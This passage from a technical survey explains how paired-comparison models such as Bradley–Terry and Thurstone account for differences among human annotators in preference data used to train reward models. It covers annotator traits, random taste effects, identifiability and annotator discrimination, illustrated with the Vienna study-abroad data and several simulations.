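London leads Paris by 0.054 on the latent scale. Because students could decline to choose, the model has cut-points at −0.160 and 0.160, and a student expresses a preference only when the latent comparison falls outside that range. The probability of preferring London is 1 − Φ(0.160 − 0.054) ≈ 0.46. Cattelan gives 0.41 for Paris and 0.13 for no preference. For a student of another subject, the probabilities become 0.55 for London, 0.33 for Paris and 0.12 for neither. If that student also knew no French, the same arithmetic would give 0.78 for London, 0.13 for Paris and 0.08 for neither.

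English has the weakest effect of the four languages, and its coefficient is less than two standard errors from zero. This may be because Austrian students have all had years of English lessons, which leaves little variation from which to estimate the effect.

Casalicchio and colleagues also found the other language effects using a different method. Their algorithm selected the same four pairings of language and university from the 40 interactions. They used the logistic curve, so their estimates must be divided by about 1.65 for comparison. After conversion, the estimated effect of good Italian on preference for Milan is 0.96, compared with 0.86 for Spanish and Barcelona, 0.75 for French and Paris, and 0.17 for English and London.

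### From objects to features

This approach works for six universities that hundreds of people have compared. But as Liu and colleagues point out, standard ranking models assume a fixed set of items, while RLHF annotators compare newly generated responses. If no response appeared in more than one of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, a single trait would require a separate difference γᵢ − γⱼ for every pair, each estimated from four labels. Even perfect estimates would not apply to a response that nobody had labeled.

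The remedy is to attach the coefficients to features of responses. Let fᵢ be a list of features of response i, such as its length or whether it refuses the request. The taste shift becomes

xₐᵀΓ(fᵢ − fⱼ),

where Γ is a table with one row per trait and one column per feature. The copy editor in the earlier example had a taste shift of −0.3 against the longer necklace response. That response is 303 words longer, so a coefficient of −0.1 per hundred words for copy editors would produce the shift. The same coefficient predicts a shift of −0.15 in any other pair whose lengths differ by 150 words, including pairs that no copy editor has seen.

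The last row of the Vienna table already has this form, since it applies to both universities that specialize in management. It also shows that a trait's effect can cancel when both options share a feature. For a management student comparing Paris with Barcelona, the row adds 0.238 to both, so the student's subject doesn't affect the choice.

Using response features makes estimation possible, but it requires assuming that each feature has the same effect on every prompt. Copy editors might dislike length in a gift recommendation and welcome it in a legal explanation, and a single coefficient would average the two. The model also can't estimate how a trait interacts with a feature that was left out. If younger annotators dislike a preachy tone, refusals tend to be preachy, and no feature measures tone, some of that dislike may show up in the coefficient for refusals.

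*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that a fixed property of an object can be absorbed into the object's own worth. If each response's worth is a free parameter, no amount of data will show how much of it comes from length. The data can still identify an interaction between length and an annotator trait when people with different traits label the same pair, because the two responses' worths are then the same for all of them. MultiPref has such overlap but PRISM does not, so an analyst of PRISM has to assume that a response's worth follows from its features. The review leaves annotator effects out of its main discussion on the grounds that their statistical foundations "remain largely open".

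### Letting the data choose the groups

With coefficients like these, the analyst decides beforehand which traits to consider and what form their effects take, for instance that each year of age counts equally. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, leave more of this to the data. Their method repeatedly splits people into groups:

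1. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone.
2. For each trait, test whether the worths stay the same as the trait varies.
3. Split the sample on the trait with the strongest evidence of change, at the cut-point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat within each group until no trait shows a significant change or the group is too small.

To carry out the second step for age, we would order people from youngest to oldest, calculate how each person's choices depart from the fitted model, and keep a running total of these departures. If age is irrelevant, the total fluctuates around zero. If younger people depart in one direction and older people in the other, the total moves steadily away from zero and turns back at the age where preferences change.

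In one of their examples, 192 people saw photographs of six contestants from the television show *Germany's Next Topmodel* and chose the more attractive woman in each pair. Age gave the strongest evidence of a change in preferences, and the best cut-point was 52. The sample had been balanced around age 30, but splitting it there would have put the boundary in the wrong place.

Strobl and colleagues also applied the method to the Vienna students. It split them first by knowledge of Italian, then by Spanish, French and main subject, and produced five groups. The worths below sum to 1 in each group, and the ratio of two universities' worths gives the odds that a student with a preference between them prefers the first.

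| Group | Students | London | Paris | Milan | St. Gallen | Barcelona | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Italian and Spanish | 8 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Good Italian, poor Spanish | 41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Poor Italian, good French, commerce | 60 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Poor Italian, good French, other subject | 105 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
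| Poor Italian and French | 89 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Commerce students with good French favor Paris over London by 0.42 to 0.33, or 56% to 44%. In Cattelan's model, which adds the effects of French and of the subject, a similar student in management (apparently Cattelan's term for commerce) slightly favors London. A tree can detect combinations of traits that matter more together than separately, without anyone specifying them.

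The method can also pick up chance patterns. The strong preference for Barcelona in the first row comes from eight students, and one or two enthusiasts could account for much of it. Strobl and colleagues allowed groups as small as five. They advise a stricter significance level for very large samples, which otherwise produce overly complex trees, and larger minimum groups when there are many objects. Both precautions apply to preference datasets. MultiPref has more than 40,000 annotations but only about 227 annotators, so five groups would average 45 people each. Each group would also need its own model of response features, because its data could not support a separate worth estimate for each response.

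Selecting interactions one at a time carries a similar risk. Casalicchio and colleagues tested this method on 200 simulated people with 20 traits, only four of which affected choices, and compared two standard rules for when to stop adding interactions. With the lenient rule (AIC), the method selected 26% of the irrelevant interactions. With the strict rule (BIC), it selected only 5% of them and still selected 96% of the real ones. The strict rule did worse when some of the influential traits were deleted from the data. In one such test, the method selected 79% of the real interactions that remained and 6% of the irrelevant ones. Real annotator surveys always omit something, so this test is probably the most realistic.

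The two methods also give different results for the same 303 students. According to Casalicchio and colleagues, students with full-time jobs favored Milan, Barcelona and Paris by 1.0 to 1.4 logistic units more than other students did, nearly as large an effect as knowing the language. The tree of Strobl and colleagues could have split on full-time employment but never did.

### Traits in a reward model

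A reward model does not need a hand-written list of features. It already converts each prompt x and response y into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), from which it calculates the score. For LLaMA 7B, an open-weight language model, Liu and colleagues put the length of this list at 4,096. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, combine it with the annotator's traits, which we now call v because x denotes the prompt:

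r(v, x, y) = vᵀΘφ(x, y).

The matrix Θ corresponds to Γ above. Each entry is how much one trait changes the weight of one feature in the reward. If v also contains a constant 1, the corresponding row of Θ determines the part of the reward that all annotators share. The probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ is σ( vᵀΘ[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)] ), so features with the same value in both responses cancel as before.

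With 20 traits and 4,096 features, Θ has 81,920 entries. Lee and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that Θ has low rank, which means that a few underlying dimensions account for all the differences between annotators. If the rank is r, the reward is a sum of r products, each of which multiplies a score calculated from the annotator's traits by a score calculated from the response's features. In their example, a scientifically minded adult who asks "What is a star?" might want an answer about plasma and gravity, while a five-year-old might want one about a glowing ball. One dimension could then be complexity, on which the technical answer and the adult would both score high. At rank 3, the model needs at most (20 + 4,096) × 3 = 12,348 numbers.

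Θ can be identified only if no combination of the products of traits and feature differences is always zero. This holds if the traits and feature differences both vary and annotators receive pairs regardless of their traits. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the last condition is not met, but Θ could still be identified if people with different traits raised similar subjects.

Lee and colleagues derive an upper limit on the reward lost by choosing responses with an estimated Θ instead of the true one. For n comparisons, d traits, m features and rank r, the limit is roughly proportional to √((d + m)r/n), compared with √(dm/n) for earlier methods. In the example with rank 3, the new limit is about 60% lower, ignoring constants. In simulations with 20 traits and up to 10,000 comparisons, their method beat two alternatives that did not use the low rank. Its advantage was largest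 at rank 1 and shrank as the rank rose to 5.

Lee and colleagues also report better results on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with 9,402 training prompts and eight responses to each. The prompts and responses are real, but the annotators are simulated. They drew user traits at random, constructed a low-rank Θ and generated the labels from it, with scores from ten existing reward models as features. The experiment shows that the method can exploit low-rank preferences when they exist, but it doesn't test whether human preferences have this structure. For that, they rely on earlier studies. A nonzero Θ also need not reflect taste, since traits that affect only discrimination can produce a Θ of rank 1.

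### The reasons behind an interaction

A significant interaction is evidence that people with different traits choose differently, but it gives little information about why. Students who know French may prefer Paris because they expect to follow the lectures more easily or because they enjoy French life. They may also know more about Paris, or have learned French because they already hoped to live there. Any of these reasons would produce the same coefficient of 0.652. The effect of full-time work is even harder to explain, and it would have been hard to predict from the question on the form.

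Stockholm is a clearer case because we know something about what the students believed. It came last overall, and Strobl and colleagues report that the researchers who ran the survey had a likely explanation, which was that most students thought lectures there were only in Swedish, when they were also in English. Had the survey recorded knowledge of Swedish, it would probably have found an interaction with Stockholm much like the one between Italian and Milan. Part of that interaction would have been error, since students who didn't know Swedish were avoiding a difficulty that did not exist. A line in the questionnaire stating the languages of instruction could have shown how large that part was.

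Participants in the photograph study were asked to compare looks, but some may have judged something else. Among those aged 52 or younger, regular viewers of the show rated one contestant, Hana, about twice as attractive as the eventual winner. Strobl and colleagues suspect that these viewers were responding to her personality. If so, the split between viewers and non-viewers reflects different criteria at least as much as different tastes in faces. Likewise, a coefficient of −0.1 for copy editors and length could reflect a considered preference for brevity or a professional habit of cutting that they might reject on reflection.

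An interaction also describes groups rather than individuals. Cattelan's model gives every student who knows English and French and does not study management the same probabilities, 0.55 for London and 0.33 for Paris. Each student's choice could easily vary, or most students may have firm preferences but disagree with one another. The language coefficients would be much the same in both cases.

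## Random effects for differences the traits leave unexplained

Two Vienna students who speak the same languages and study the same subject can still want to go to different universities. If each holds to that preference from one comparison to the next, they differ in taste, although nothing on the questionnaire explains why. Böckenholt (2001), in *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data*, built such differences into the logistic model. As Cattelan sets it out, the worth of option i to person a becomes

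μₐᵢ = μᵢ + xₐ·γᵢ + uₐᵢ.

The last term is the random annotator effect from the general equation. Each person has one effect per option, and the model assumes that a person's effects come from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The variances in Σ describe how widely people's liking for each option varies, and the covariances describe whether people who especially like one option also tend to like another. The analyst estimates the entries of Σ, which are far fewer than the individual effects.

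We can learn nothing about Σ from one choice per person. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the longer response. Everyone may lean slightly toward length and choose the longer response with probability 0.6, or 60% may always want length and 40% never. A second, similar pair separates the two cases, because 36% of annotators will choose the longer response both times in the first case and 60% will in the second. Böckenholt (2006) notes in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses* that rankings have the same problem, since variation between people and variation within a person are confounded until each person has responded to more than one set of options.

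### Circular choices

Random annotator effects do not remove the need for pair-specific errors. Without those errors,

z_AB + z_BC = (T_A − T_B) + (T_B − T_C) = z_AC.

Under Thurstone's original model, an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, however widely tastes vary. A student comparing six universities judges 15 pairs and can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of choice, of which only 6! = 720 correspond to a ranking. The model gives each of the other 32,048 a probability of zero, so one student with a circular pattern would rule out every possible set of worths. For this reason Maydeu-Olivares, in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data*, considers the model suitable for rankings but not for paired comparisons.

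With Takane's pair-specific errors, every pattern becomes possible, because the errors for AB and BC need not add up to the error for AC. For three equally popular options, with independent tastes of variance τ² and errors of variance ω², the probability of a circular pattern works out as

1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin( τ² / (2τ² + ω²) ).

It is zero when there are no errors and 1/4 when there is nothing else.

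In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) estimated an error variance of 0.29 for 294 Spanish students who compared seven compact cars in all 21 pairs. They fixed the taste variances of two cars at 1, and their estimates for the other five ranged from 0.47 to 1.60. With τ² = 1 and ω² = 0.29, the formula gives circular choices in about 3% of triples. They also found no evidence that some pairs had larger errors than others. That is convenient because, in Maydeu-Olivares's simulations, also with seven options, a model with one common error variance could be estimated from 100 people, while a model with a separate variance for each pair needed about 1,000. MultiPref has four labels per pair, so an analyst using it has little choice but to assume a common variance.

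Independent errors produce circular preferences at random, but some circular preferences are systematic. Böckenholt describes a repetition of an experiment by Amos Tversky with four lotteries, whose prizes fell from $20 to $17 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 10/24. Between neighboring lotteries, one participant chose the larger prize more often than not (61%, 52% and 58% of the time), but chose the $20 lottery over the $17 one only 43% of the time. Apparently the participant ignored small differences in probability and paid attention to large ones. One circular pattern occurred in 22% of cases, whereas a model with stable values and independent errors predicted 12%. Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), in *Modelling intransitive preferences*, let the value of an option depend on what it is compared with, and their model predicted 21%. Annotators could easily behave the same way, for instance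 by judging on tone when two responses are about equally long and on length when they are not.

### Which covariances the choices can identify

It is tempting to read Σ as a map of people's values, with positive covariances between things that the same people like. Unfortunately, very different matrices can imply exactly the same choices. Cattelan gives an example with three options:

| | First matrix | Second matrix |
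|---|---|---|
| Variances for A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 1.5, 1.25 |
| Covariances for AB, AC and BC | 0, 0, 0 | 0.125, 0, 0.375 |
| Variances of A − B, A − C and B − C | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |

In the first population, tastes for the three options are independent and have equal variance. In the second, people who like B also tend to like C, and opinions differ most about B. The variance of A − B is 2 in both populations (1 + 1 in the first and 0.75 + 1.5 − 2(0.125) in the second). The variances of the other differences and the covariances between differences also match, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two populations.

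This happens for the same reason that a general effect of age cancelled out, which is that choices depend only on differences between latent values. We can turn the first population into the second by adding the same amount to all three of a person's latent values. The amount varies from person to person and is correlated with their tastes, but it changes none of their choices. In general, if d is a list with one number per option, adding dᵢ + dⱼ to every entry σᵢⱼ of Σ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, provided the result is still a valid covariance matrix. The scale is also arbitrary, so multiplying Σ and the error variance by a constant c, and the worths by √c, leaves the probabilities unchanged too. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, worked out which covariance structures are equivalent in this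 sense. With n options, the analyst has to fix n + 2 numbers by convention, including one of the worths.

These conventions can change the apparent findings. When Cattelan fitted the model to the Vienna data without the students' traits, the correlation between liking Barcelona and liking London was 0.058 under one convention and −0.064 under another, with identical fit. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández studied 96 women who chose which of six celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. In their first solution, liking for the speed skater Bonnie Blair correlated positively and significantly with liking for four of the other five, but none of those four correlations was significant in an equivalent solution.

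The data do identify how much people differ over one pair compared with another, and how large those differences are relative to the pair-specific error. For options i and j, the taste variance of the comparison is σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2σᵢⱼ. For Paris and St. Gallen, Cattelan's first solution has a taste variance of 2.99 and an error variance of 0.180, and the second has 3.38 and 0.203. The ratio of taste variance to error variance is 16.6 in both solutions. For Barcelona and Milan it is only 3.1, so students disagreed much less about those two.

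The same calculation shows whether individual students wavered or held firm preferences that differed, which the language coefficients did not. For London and Paris the ratio is 10.5, so about 91% of the variation in the latent comparison came from tastes that also showed up in the student's other choices. Most students therefore had firm preferences, at least while they answered the questionnaire. The remaining 9% may not all be wavering, because each student judged each pair only once, and a firm opinion that applied only to London against Paris would also count as pair-specific error.

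Tsai and Böckenholt (2002), in *Two-level linear paired comparison models*, applied a model with random effects to a study of values that used graded paired comparisons. They point out that researchers had used such data for decades to estimate average differences between items and had only recently noticed that the data also show how individuals differ. They warn that the identification constraints limit what the estimated covariances can mean. Comparisons of freedom, equality and security, for example, could show whether people differ more over freedom against security than over freedom against equality, but not whether people who care more about freedom also care more about equality. The comparisons would still be useful to a developer who wants to know where annotators' values diverge.

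### From options to features

An annotator in a preference dataset will usually see a given response only once. The departures uₐᵢ and uₐⱼ then appear in a single latent comparison, together with its pair-specific error, and nothing in the labels can separate them. The solution is again to use features of responses, this time with a personal weight on each feature:

uₐᵢ = wₐ·fᵢ, so that the random taste shift is wₐ·(fᵢ − fⱼ).

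The weights wₐ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Ψ. An annotator who likes long answers more than others with the same traits has a positive weight on length, and that weight affects every pair in which the lengths differ. The taste variance now depends on the pair:

τ²ᵢⱼ = (fᵢ − fⱼ)ᵀ Ψ (fᵢ − fⱼ).

The necklace responses differ by 303 words. If length is the only feature and its weight has a standard deviation of 0.2 per hundred words, their taste variance is (0.2 × 3.03)² ≈ 0.37. Two responses of equal length would have a taste variance of zero.

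Böckenholt's general formula includes personal weights on observed attributes, which market researchers use to predict demand for products that don't exist yet. It also allows for unobserved attributes, which models of personality questionnaires rely on. In *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, a statement's appeal to a test taker is the sum of its average appeal, an error, and the test taker's score on an unobserved trait multiplied by the statement's loading on that trait. A reward model could likewise learn an unnamed dimension on which responses and annotators both vary, though someone would then have to work out what the dimension represents.

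Features also remove most of the ambiguity in the covariances. Two comparisons by the same annotator, with feature differences d₁ and d₂, have latent covariance d₁ᵀΨd₂. If the differences in the data are varied enough, these covariances determine every entry of Ψ relative to the error variance. The ambiguity remains only when some linear combination of the features is the same for both responses in every pair. For example, if three of the features were "full answer", "partial answer" and "refusal", every response would have exactly one of them, so the three would always sum to 1 and the model would have to omit one.

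This approach requires a stronger assumption about tastes. A constant weight on length means that someone who prefers 200 words to 100 also prefers 2,000 to 1,900. More plausibly, people have a preferred length and dislike responses that are shorter or longer. Böckenholt notes that such "ideal-point" models may do better than linear ones when people choose the option closest to what they want.

### How taste differences flatten a pooled model

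Suppose that response i leads response j by g, counting the shared worths and the covariate effects. Take an annotator with a discrimination of 1 and no position bias. The latent comparison is

z = g + s + ε,

where s is the random taste shift, with variance τ², and ε is the pair-specific error, with variance 1. An annotator with a known shift s chooses i with probability Φ(g + s). A pooled model has no access to s and can fit only the average over annotators. Since s and ε are independent and normal, their sum is normal with variance 1 + τ², and the average is

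P(i over j) = Φ( g / √(1 + τ²) ).

With a gap of 1 and a taste variance of 3, the probability of choosing i, averaged over annotators, is Φ(1/2) ≈ 0.69. For an annotator of average taste, it is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The pooled model therefore estimates a gap of 0.5. It would estimate the same gap if all annotators had identical tastes but a discrimination of 0.5, so it cannot distinguish differences in taste from noisy judgment.

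If annotators disagree, about 28% of them have a latent gap below zero and actually prefer j, whereas if they are all blunt, everyone slightly prefers i. If each annotator also labeled a second pair with the same gap and feature differences, blunt annotators would switch sides 43% of the time, and annotators with firm but different tastes only 20% of the time.

In the Vienna data, London leads Paris by 1.41 standard deviations of the pair-specific error, and the taste variance is 10.5 times the error variance. The formula therefore gives a pooled lead of 1.41/√11.5 ≈ 0.42. When Cattelan fitted a model that ignored which student had made which choice, the estimated lead was 0.43. Someone who read that figure as a description of individual students would wrongly conclude that they were nearly indifferent between the two cities.

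In a reward model, the flattening also varies between pairs. Taste variance is large for pairs that differ in features people disagree about and small for others, so the pooled score gap shrinks more for a disputed difference in length than for a difference in accuracy that everyone values equally. The formula is exact only when errors are normal and discrimination is equal across annotators. With logistic errors or unequal discrimination, the average has no such simple form, but taste differences still flatten it.

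### Fitting the model

Pooled analyses usually treat every label as independent. Tsai and Böckenholt (2001), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor and ideal point models*, call this a serious misspecification when the same people judge many pairs. One consequence is that standard errors come out too small. In the Vienna data, they were about 4% and 7% of the estimated worths for London and Paris when Cattelan assumed independence, and about 6% and 12% in the model with random effects.

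Random effects make the model computationally hard to fit. Given an annotator's taste weights, the labels are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. But we don't know the weights, so we have to average that product over all their possible values. This takes one integral per annotator, with as many dimensions as there are random effects. Ordinary numerical integration works for one or two features, and Böckenholt's 2001 article showed that standard multilevel software can fit the logistic version. The full model for six universities needs 303 integrals of dimension 5, or of dimension 15 if we integrate over the latent comparisons instead, and at that size the usual methods become slow or inaccurate.

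Monte Carlo EM, which Tsai and Böckenholt adapted to paired comparisons, replaces the integrals with simulation:

1. Start from a guess at the worths, the covariate coefficients and the covariance matrix.
2. For each annotator, simulate many sets of tastes and latent comparisons that are consistent with the annotator's labels and the current guess.
3. Re-estimate the parameters as if the simulated values were data. Worths and coefficients come from a regression, and the covariance matrix from the average squares and products of the simulated tastes.
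4. Repeat until the estimates settle.

The method is based on the full likelihood, so it uses all the information in the labels. However, it needs many simulations, which leave some random variation in the estimates.

Pairwise likelihood gives up some information to save computing time. The analyst takes each annotator's labels two at a time, calculates the probability of each pair, and multiplies the results. Each probability involves only a two-dimensional normal distribution. A Vienna student who made all 15 comparisons contributes 105 pairs, and a MultiPref annotator with 184 labels contributes 16,836. The product is not a true likelihood, because each label appears in it many times. But the estimates still converge on the right values as the number of annotators grows, and the analyst can calculate valid standard errors by treating each annotator as one independent unit.

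Cattelan compared the methods on simulated data from 100 people who judged four options. In the harder of two settings, full maximum likelihood did best, although its search for the maximum sometimes stopped at the wrong point. The average pairwise estimate was off by at most 16%, compared with 44% for a faster method that first reduces the data to correlations between choices. The faster method would also be poorly suited to preference data because it needs many people to have judged the same pairs.

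Taste variances were much harder to estimate than worths. With pairwise likelihood, estimates of a worth whose true value was 1 had a standard deviation of 0.33 across simulated datasets, while estimates of a variance whose true value was 4 had a standard deviation of 2.15. More labels from the same 100 people would help only up to a point, because the precision of a population variance estimate also depends on how many people are sampled. MultiPref has only about 227 people for this purpose.

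### Annotators with few labels

A fitted model also estimates each annotator's own weights. Each estimate combines the annotator's labels with the population distribution, which pulls it toward the population mean. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger when the annotator has given fewer labels.

We can work out roughly how strong it is for a single feature. Let ψ be the variance of the weight on length, and suppose the annotator has labeled n pairs whose lengths differ by d hundred words. A choice between two options carries at most 2/π ≈ 0.64 as much information as the latent comparison behind it. If the choices are close, the annotator's own labels therefore receive a share of about

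ψ / ( ψ + 1/(0.64·n·d²) )

in the estimate, and the population mean receives the rest. Take ψ = 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 0.2, and d = 1. After 10 labels the share is 0.20, and after 184 it is 0.82. If the population mean is zero and an annotator's true weight is −0.3, a strong taste for brevity, the estimate will average −0.06 after 10 labels and −0.25 after 184. With several features the labels have to be spread across all of them, and shrinkage is stronger. PRISM is closer to the first case. Its participants held about five conversations each, and four ratings per conversation determine only three independent comparisons, or about 16 per person.

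Shrinkage is sensible on average, since an annotator with 10 labels could easily appear to have a strong taste by chance. But it makes unusual annotators look more typical than they are. If the model includes traits, the estimate moves toward the mean for people with the same traits, so a copy editor who loves long answers and has given 10 labels will look much like other copy editors. The estimates also understate how much annotators differ. In the example, estimates based on 10 labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 across annotators, less than half the true 0.2. A developer who wants to know how much tastes vary should therefore use ψ, not the spread of the individual estimates.

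## Sharpness of judgment, position bias and use of ties

The flattening calculation gave every annotator a discrimination of 1 and no position bias. Real annotators differ in how closely they read, how much they favor the first response, and how readily they declare a tie. These habits concern how people judge rather than what they value, so a developer trying to preserve values would want to estimate the habits' effects and remove them.

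### One discrimination for each annotator

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, give each annotator a separate noise level. In their heterogeneous Thurstone model, annotator a perceives response i as having the value μᵢ + εᵢ/αₐ and chooses the response that seems better, so that

P(i over j) = F( αₐ(μᵢ − μⱼ) ),

where F is the normal or the logistic curve. This is the general equation without taste shifts or position bias. With the normal curve and a worth gap of 0.5, an annotator with a discrimination of 2 chooses the better response 84% of the time, and one with a discrimination of 0.5 does so 60% of the time.

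An earlier method, Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, starts from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and assumes that annotators sometimes report the opposite of their judgment:

P(i over j) = ηₐ σ(μᵢ − μⱼ) + (1 − ηₐ) σ(μⱼ − μᵢ).

In Crowd-BT, ηₐ is the probability that annotator a reports the judgment faithfully. The two models differ most on easy pairs. An annotator who picks the better response 62% of the time when the gap is 1 on the logistic scale could be fitted by either model. The heterogeneous model does so with a discrimination of 0.5 and predicts 88% at a gap of 4. Crowd-BT does so with ηₐ ≈ 0.77 and predicts only 76%, because under that model the annotator misreports 23% of judgments however obvious the answer is. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who click the wrong button, while the heterogeneous model suits those who miss fine differences. Jin and colleagues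 prefer their heterogeneous model because it keeps Thurstone's treatment of noise as part of perceiving each item, and so extends to rankings of three or more items.

The likelihood is awkward to maximize because worths and discriminations multiply each other. But if we hold either set fixed, finding the other is a well-behaved (convex) problem. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Start with equal worths and a discrimination of 1 for everyone.
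2. Move the worths a small step in the direction that makes the labels more probable.
3. Subtract the average worth, so that the worths sum to zero.
4. Move each annotator's discrimination a small step in the direction that makes that person's labels more probable.
5. Repeat until the estimates settle.

In step 2, each label influences the worths in proportion to its annotator's discrimination. On a close pair, a label from an annotator with discrimination 2 has about four times the influence of one from an annotator with discrimination 0.5. Step 4 raises the discrimination of annotators who agree with the current worths, especially where the gaps are large. Jin and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round until only sampling error remains, provided the starting point is close enough to the truth. They leave finding a method that guarantees such a starting point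 to future work.

They tested the algorithm on 20 simulated items and nine annotators. In most settings, three of the annotators were sharper than the other six. The table gives Kendall's τ between the estimated and true rankings, averaged over 100 runs. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. "Reversed" annotators have negative discrimination and tend to choose the worse item.

| Discrimination of the three and the six | Labels per annotator | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Heterogeneous |
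|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 | about 304 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 10 and 0.25 | about 304 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 10 and 0.25, a third reversed | about 304 | 0.614 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | about 76 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| 5 and 0.25 | about 76 | 0.663 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| 5 and 0.25, a third reversed | about 76 | 0.305 | 0.712 | 0.709 |

Modeling discrimination helps a great deal when annotators differ widely and hurts slightly when they do not. The choice between the two heterogeneous methods hardly matters.

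In the last row, the heterogeneous model's τ had a standard deviation of 0.380 across the 100 runs, against 0.051 without reversed annotators. The lower average and wide spread are almost exactly what we would see if about six runs had reversed the ranking and the rest had done as well as before. Such reversals are possible because flipping the sign of every worth and every discrimination leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the starting values favor one version over the other. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that starting every annotator's discrimination at 1 assumes a trustworthy majority. Two thirds of the annotators were trustworthy here, but with sparse data that majority was not always enough to prevent a reversed ranking.

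On real data the gains were smaller. In one test, 199 crowdworkers each compared the populations of 16 pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 15. The Bradley–Terry model ordered 92 of the 105 possible pairs correctly (τ = 0.752), Crowd-BT 93 and the heterogeneous model 94. In the Reading Level dataset, where 624 workers compared the difficulty of 490 English texts, τ rose from 0.347 to 0.374 with Crowd-BT and 0.376 with the heterogeneous model.

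### The gain in precision

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, the heterogeneous model estimates every difference in worth with lower variance than a model that sets every discrimination to the same constant. The proof assumes that the heterogeneous model is correct and that discriminations really differ.

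The theorem needs a qualification. Its key step uses the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can reach. But the simpler model's estimates generally converge to something other than the true worths, as Xie and colleagues note, and the bound does not cover that case. If all the discriminations were close to 0.5 and the simpler model set them to 1, it would estimate gaps about half as large as the true ones, with standard errors about half as large too. Its variance would be lower only because it had shrunk the scale. The formal assumptions allow this because they fix the zero of the worths but not their unit.

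The claim is broadly right once both models are on a common scale, and we can calculate the gain in a simple case. On close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to the square of its annotator's discrimination. If half the annotators have a discrimination of 1.5 and half 0.5, and everyone labels the same pairs, the average discrimination is 1 and the average square is 1.25. An analyst who knew the discriminations could then estimate gaps with 20% less variance, as if there were 25% more labels.

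Having to estimate the discriminations reduces that gain somewhat. In simulations by Jin and colleagues with about 76 labels per annotator and discriminations of 2.5 and 1, the plain Bradley–Terry model slightly outperformed the heterogeneous one (0.708 against 0.702). When Xie and colleagues reanalyzed the Reading Level data, their three heterogeneous versions again ranked the texts better than the pooled ones, with τ between 0.368 and 0.375 against 0.338 and 0.340. However, the pooled logistic model had a lower squared error than all three.

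### Discrimination as a function of traits

Workers in the Reading Level dataset gave about 20 labels each, which is very little for estimating a personal discrimination. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, compute it from the annotator's recorded traits instead. With v for the traits and φ(x, y) for the features of prompt x and response y, as in the low-rank reward model of Lee and colleagues, their model is

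P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( α(v) · θᵀ[φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)] ), with α(v) = ψ₀(v) + δᵀψ(v).

The weights θ define one reward for all annotators. The analyst chooses ψ₀, the fixed part of the discrimination, in advance. The list ψ(v) contains other functions of the traits, and the analyst estimates their coefficients δ from the data. For example, if ψ₀ is always 1 and ψ records only whether an annotator has medical training, δ = 0.5 gives trained annotators a discrimination of 1.5 and everyone else 1. The model can then predict the discrimination of someone who has not yet labeled anything.

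The fixed part is there to pin down the scale. Multiply every discrimination by a constant c and divide θ by c, and no choice probability changes. We can identify θ only if the new discriminations break the rules of the model, that is, if no coefficients δ′ satisfy

c ψ₀(v) + c δᵀψ(v) = ψ₀(v) + δ′ᵀψ(v) for all v.

Rearranging gives (c − 1) ψ₀(v) = (δ′ − cδ)ᵀψ(v). If the functions in ψ are linearly independent and ψ₀ is not a linear combination of them, this holds only for c = 1 and δ′ = δ, so the scale is fixed. But if ψ₀(v) = kᵀψ(v) for some constant vector k, then δ′ = cδ + (c − 1)k satisfies the equation for every c, and the data cannot determine θ.

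This can easily happen by accident. Let ψ₀ be 1 for everyone, and let ψ contain one indicator for annotators under 40 and another for those 40 or over. The two indicators always sum to 1, so ψ₀ is a combination of them. Coefficients of 0 and 0.5 give the groups discriminations of 1 and 1.5. Coefficients of 1 and 2 give 2 and 3, which fit equally well if θ is halved. Coefficients of −2 and −2.5 give −1 and −1.5, which fit equally well if the sign of θ is reversed.

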